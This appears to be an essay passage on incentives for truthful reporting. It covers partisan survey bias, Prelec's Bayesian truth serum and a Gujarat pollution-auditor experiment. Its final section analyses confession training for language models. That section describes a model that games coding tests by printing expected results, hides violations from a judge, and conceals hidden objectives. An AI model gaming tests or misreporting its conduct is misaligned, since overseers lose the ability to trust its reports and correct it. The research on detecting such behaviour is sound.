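Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, measured the bias more directly. In 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president, they asked nationally representative samples of Americans five questions each on topics such as unemployment, the federal debt and the number of people without health insurance. Randomly chosen respondents earned $1 (in 2004) or $2 (in 2008) for each correct answer. In 2008, another group earned nothing but read that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" to answer accurately. Time limits made it hard to look up the answers.

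The researchers called an error congenial if it flattered the person's own party, and uncongenial if it did the reverse. They measured partisan bias as the share of congenial errors minus the share of uncongenial ones. People who are merely ignorant should make both kinds about equally often.

| Survey and group | Congenial errors | Correct | Uncongenial errors | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
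| Both years, no incentive | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 points |
| Both years, paid | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 points |
| 2008, no incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| 2008, paid | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |
| 2008, unpaid appeal | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |

Payment removed nearly half of the bias across the two surveys and over 60% of it in 2008, but the estimates are imprecise. For the two surveys together, the plausible reduction ranges from almost nothing to about 10 points. In 2008 alone, the effects of both incentives passed the usual test of significance only because Prior and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction.

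The 5.4 points that disappeared may include sincere answers. Prior and colleagues describe a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and infers that it must be high because a Republican is in the White House. She believes her guess when she types it, so she isn't lying. With $2 at stake, she might search her memory for longer or distrust her shortcut, and then the payment would have improved b as well as r. The 6.1 points that remained may also include some cheerleading, since some people may enjoy defending their party more than they want $2.

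The results for well-informed people are better evidence of insincerity. Without incentives, partisan bias was larger among people who knew more about politics in general. With incentives, this pattern disappeared, while the least knowledgeable people answered much as before. The people most likely to remember the right answer seem to have been setting it aside when they had no incentive to give it.

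The unpaid appeal worked about as well as the money. This makes sense if many people had taken a factual question as an invitation to give their opinion, but it is hard to explain if they were weighing party loyalty against cash. In Montpellier, similarly, an oath had a larger effect when the instructions called a false message a lie. For the half of the 2008 sample whose questions mentioned President Bush by name, the incentives seemed to work only about half as well, although that difference could be due to chance.

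Later work has disputed how much of the partisan gap is cheerleading. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) describes an experiment in which people chose one of five news articles on a topic, then rated statements about it as true or false. One article came from a left-leaning source, one from a right-leaning source, one from an expert source and two from mainstream sources. Some participants were paid for correct answers, and a substantial gap between the parties remained. A participant could select her evidence first, like the reader in Byrnes's example who looks up violent socialists. If she then answers from the article she has read, she may be wrong but sincere, and paying for correct answers comes too late to help unless it also changes what she reads.

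A further objection to all such experiments is that paying for accuracy always means, in practice, paying for agreement with whoever marks the answers. Suppose a man thinks the government's unemployment figures are faked and the true rate is 12%. If he knows the official rate is 5%, he can collect his $2 by typing 5. The researchers would record that payment had uncovered an accurate belief, although he still believes the rate is 12%. This hardly matters for a thesis deadline, because nobody disputes the calendar. It matters more when the respondent distrusts the answer key, and some questions have no answer key.

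### Using other people's answers as the check

No record shows whether a student is happy with her supervisor, so a scoring rule has nothing to compare her answer with. Drazen Prelec, who later worked on the experiment with Korean characters, proposed in 2004 to compare it with the answers of other people. His method, the Bayesian truth serum, puts two questions to everyone: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? It then scores each person's own answer by

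information score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the predicted share is an average (the geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. If 30% of students say that they are unhappy and the predicted share was 20%, each of those students scores ln(0.30/0.20) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the predicted share for "happy" was 80% and only 70% gave that answer, each of them scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The score favours answers that are more common than people predicted, which need not be the most common ones.

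Honesty pays under this rule because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose all the students start out thinking that their department is equally likely to be a bad one, where 50% are unhappy, or a good one, where 10% are. A student who is unhappy herself should now put the chance of a bad department at 5 in 6, since

0.5 × 0.50 ÷ (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.83

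She therefore expects about 43% of students to be unhappy. A happy student, by the same reasoning, expects about 24%. The average prediction will lie between the two, so the unhappy student expects "unhappy" to turn out more common than people predict, and the happy student expects it to turn out less common. If everyone else answers honestly and the department is large, their expected scores are:

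| How she feels | If she says "unhappy" | If she says "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| Unhappy | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| Happy | −0.45 | 0.03 |

Each student does best by answering honestly, and the person who pays them doesn't need to know the truth or even what the students believed beforehand. Prelec adds a second score for the predictions, based on the logarithm of the share each person predicted for each answer. This is another proper scoring rule, so nobody has a reason to misstate what she expects others to say.

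The argument depends on several assumptions. The students must start from the same view of how common each feeling is, and must revise it by Bayes' rule when they consult their own feelings. Students with the same feeling must reach the same prediction, and students with different feelings must reach different ones. There must be enough respondents that one person's answer hardly changes the averages. Respondents must also care about their expected score, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know what a logarithm is. In practice, an experimenter may have to tell people that honest answers score best and rely on them to believe it.

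Above all, each student must expect the others to be honest. Suppose the students were predicted to answer 30% "unhappy" and 70% "happy", but only 5% say "unhappy" because most unhappy students fear the supervisor. "Happy" then scores ln(0.95/0.70), or 0.31, while "unhappy" scores ln(0.05/0.30), or −1.79, so the few who admit they are unhappy earn less than those who hide it. If the students foresee this and predict 5%, both answers score zero and the payment gives no reason to prefer either. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone, but it isn't the only one. If everybody swapped the words "happy" and "unhappy", the scores would be the same as if everybody had told the truth.

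The information score also depends only on respondents' answers and predictions. Suppose students answer the question "Will you finish by June?", and 80% say yes when the predicted share was 60%. Each student who says yes scores ln(0.80/0.60), or 0.29, even if only 40% of them go on to finish. A student who has wrongly convinced herself that she will finish by June still does best by reporting that belief. The method can bring r closer to b for questions that no record can settle, but it can't reduce b − p, because it doesn't use p. For the same reason, a student who infers from her four years on a project that she loves it would earn as much as one who really does.

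### Auditors who work for the firms they inspect

When someone can check the facts, it may be possible both to raise k and to remove s, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times a year and measures what comes out of the chimney and the waste pipe. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor can expect to lose the client by reporting violations and to gain others by being known as lenient.

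The audit system had serious safeguards on paper. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, had to recertify auditors every two years, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors found to have filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

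Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives. They randomly divided 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, into two groups. One group kept the old system for two years. In the other, four things changed:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
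- **Central payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges returned without notice to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

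Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could check both groups of auditors' reports against independent readings. For particulates, the dust and soot in boiler smoke, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were above it. The auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Reporting a reading just below the limit probably attracts less attention than reporting a suspiciously low one.

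| All pollutants, end of second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often auditors reported compliance than engineers found it | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| How far auditors' readings fell below the engineers' | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but it didn't end them. For particulates, auditors still reported that 39% of plants were just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

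Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, which let Duflo and colleagues rule out several other explanations. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. Better auditors choosing the new system couldn't produce this difference. Extra income that made auditors more scrupulous in general couldn't either, since a firm would then have become more honest at all its plants. The firms seem to have known how to report accurately all along, and to have done so where the system rewarded it.

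It is less clear which of the four changes caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced them as a package. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some would probably fail alone. With back-checks but no random assignment, for example, an auditor would still want a reputation for leniency. The accuracy pay began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but its start date was not chosen at random, so something else may have changed at the same time.

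The factories also polluted less, because the regulator was ready to act on honest reports. Six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, which fits the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

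In the report formula, random assignment and central payment reduce s, while back-checks and accuracy pay raise k. The higher fee may also have paid for sampling that otherwise wouldn't have happened, an effect the formula leaves out. An auditor who never took a sample has no belief about the pollution and writes down a convenient number, like the student who says 0.80 because supervisors enjoy hearing it. Telling him to be sincere would be useless, because he needs enough money to take the sample and a reason to expect that somebody will notice if he doesn't.

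Even an honest auditor's reading could understate a plant's usual emissions. Plants knew the audit dates in advance under both systems, so a manager could run the filters on the morning of the audit and turn them off in the evening. The engineers' surprise visits protect against this better than any payment to the auditor.

The system then relies on the engineers. Duflo and colleagues treat their readings as the truth, with good reason. The engineers' colleges never audited plants of this kind, so they had no clients to please, and their readings didn't bunch just below the limit as the auditors' did. But a permanent system would give factories time to learn who does the back-checks and how to influence them. Having another college repeat a few of the engineers' readings would help. The layers of checking don't have to continue indefinitely, because each check only has to make a false report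 unprofitable on average. If an auditor gains 10,000 rupees from a false report and loses 100,000 when a back-check exposes it, a 20% chance of exposure is twice what is needed to deter him.

Measuring an auditor's accuracy is also hard because pollution varies from week to week, so an honest auditor's reading will differ from one that an engineer takes ten days later. The bonus formula averaged the differences across pollutants, which reduces this noise. But as Duflo and colleagues present the formula, a reading that was too high for one pollutant could cancel one that was too low for another. An auditor who invented all his numbers might do well if his errors happened to balance.

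### Rewarding a model for confessing

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI separated a language model's reward for honest reporting from its reward for the task. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), a paper on a related method, the model gives its main answer and then produces a separate confession about what it did. The researchers reward the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model performed the task.

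Suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests. It cheats by recognising the tests and printing the expected results, and earns 10 points. If a single score covered everything the model wrote, admitting the trick could cost it the 10 points, so training would favour concealment. With separate scores, it keeps the 10 points whatever it confesses, and might earn one more for an honest account:

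| What it writes in the confession | Task score | Confession score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I recognised the tests and printed the results" | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| "I solved the problem as you asked" | 10 | 0 | 10 |

For the confession, s in the report formula no longer includes the task reward. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, by contrast, one score covered both the answer and the reasoning before it, and the model learned to make excuses for the answers that earned the reward.

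The separation gives the model no reason to stop cheating, since the trick still earns its 10 points. In Gujarat, the factories cleaned up because the regulator could punish them for what an honest auditor wrote. If OpenAI similarly lowered the task score after each confession, it would reward concealment again. It could instead use confessions to find the tests a model can cheat on and fix them, without lowering the score on the task where the model confessed. Even this might discourage confessions if the model learned to connect them with losing easy points later in training.

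*Split Personality Training* credits the method with a low rate of false negatives, which are violations the model doesn't admit. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 100 of 1,000 answers and admits 95 of these violations, giving a false-negative rate of 5%. If it never confesses to anything it didn't do, 905 answers carry no confession, and only five of those, or about 0.6%, contain a violation. A user could then rely much more on a report that admits no violation than on the answer alone. But the researchers can count only the violations they know about. If the model had broken its instructions in another 50 answers without anyone noticing, and had confessed to none of them, the real rate would be 55 out of 150, or 37%.

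The judge who scores the confessions is therefore in the same position as the engineers in Gujarat, but has a harder job. An engineer can put a probe in the chimney, whereas the judge has to work out from the model's output whether it followed its instructions. Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to having broken a rule, but a 70% probability to the judge missing it. If it earns a point whenever its confession agrees with the judge, it will earn more on average by denying the violation. This is the same problem as that of the man who distrusts official statistics, and raising the reward makes it worse, because the model then has more to gain from predicting the judge. Researchers can reduce the problem by training on tasks where they planted an opportunity to cheat and know whether the model took it. But the model may not be as honest about kinds of misconduct they didn't think to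 test.

The evidence on this last question is mostly encouraging so far, but thin. *Split Personality Training* describes work by Li and colleagues (2025), who trained models only to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. The paper also describes work at Anthropic in which training a model to be more honest in ordinary conversation improved its reports about itself. If honesty in easy cases carries over to hard ones, a judge doesn't need to be able to check everything. But researchers planted the hidden objectives in such tests, and an objective that arose by accident might be harder for the model to report.

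Split personality training separates the two roles further. It puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model does its main work and on for the report. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model does that work, whereas confession training adjusts the weights the model works with and could in theory make it perform worse. The adapter gives the reporter less protection from training on the task, because the reporter still runs on top of the main model. If that training has changed what the model represents about its own conduct, the reporter can draw only on the changed version.

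Neither method can make a model report what it doesn't know. If it misread an instruction and believes that it complied, it will honestly report that it complied, and a reward for sincerity should leave that error uncorrected. *Split Personality Training* cites research by Binder and colleagues (2024), among others, which found that language models have some privileged access to information about themselves, and that their self-reports are causally linked to their internal states. A model may therefore be able to report things about itself that an observer can't see. But it may also do things for reasons that it can't report, and then a judge who rewarded it for giving a reason would train it to invent one. It would be safer to give some reward for "I don't know why I did that", as Bullock and colleagues did for their survey respondents, provided that the reward is too small to make "I don't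 know" the best answer to everything.
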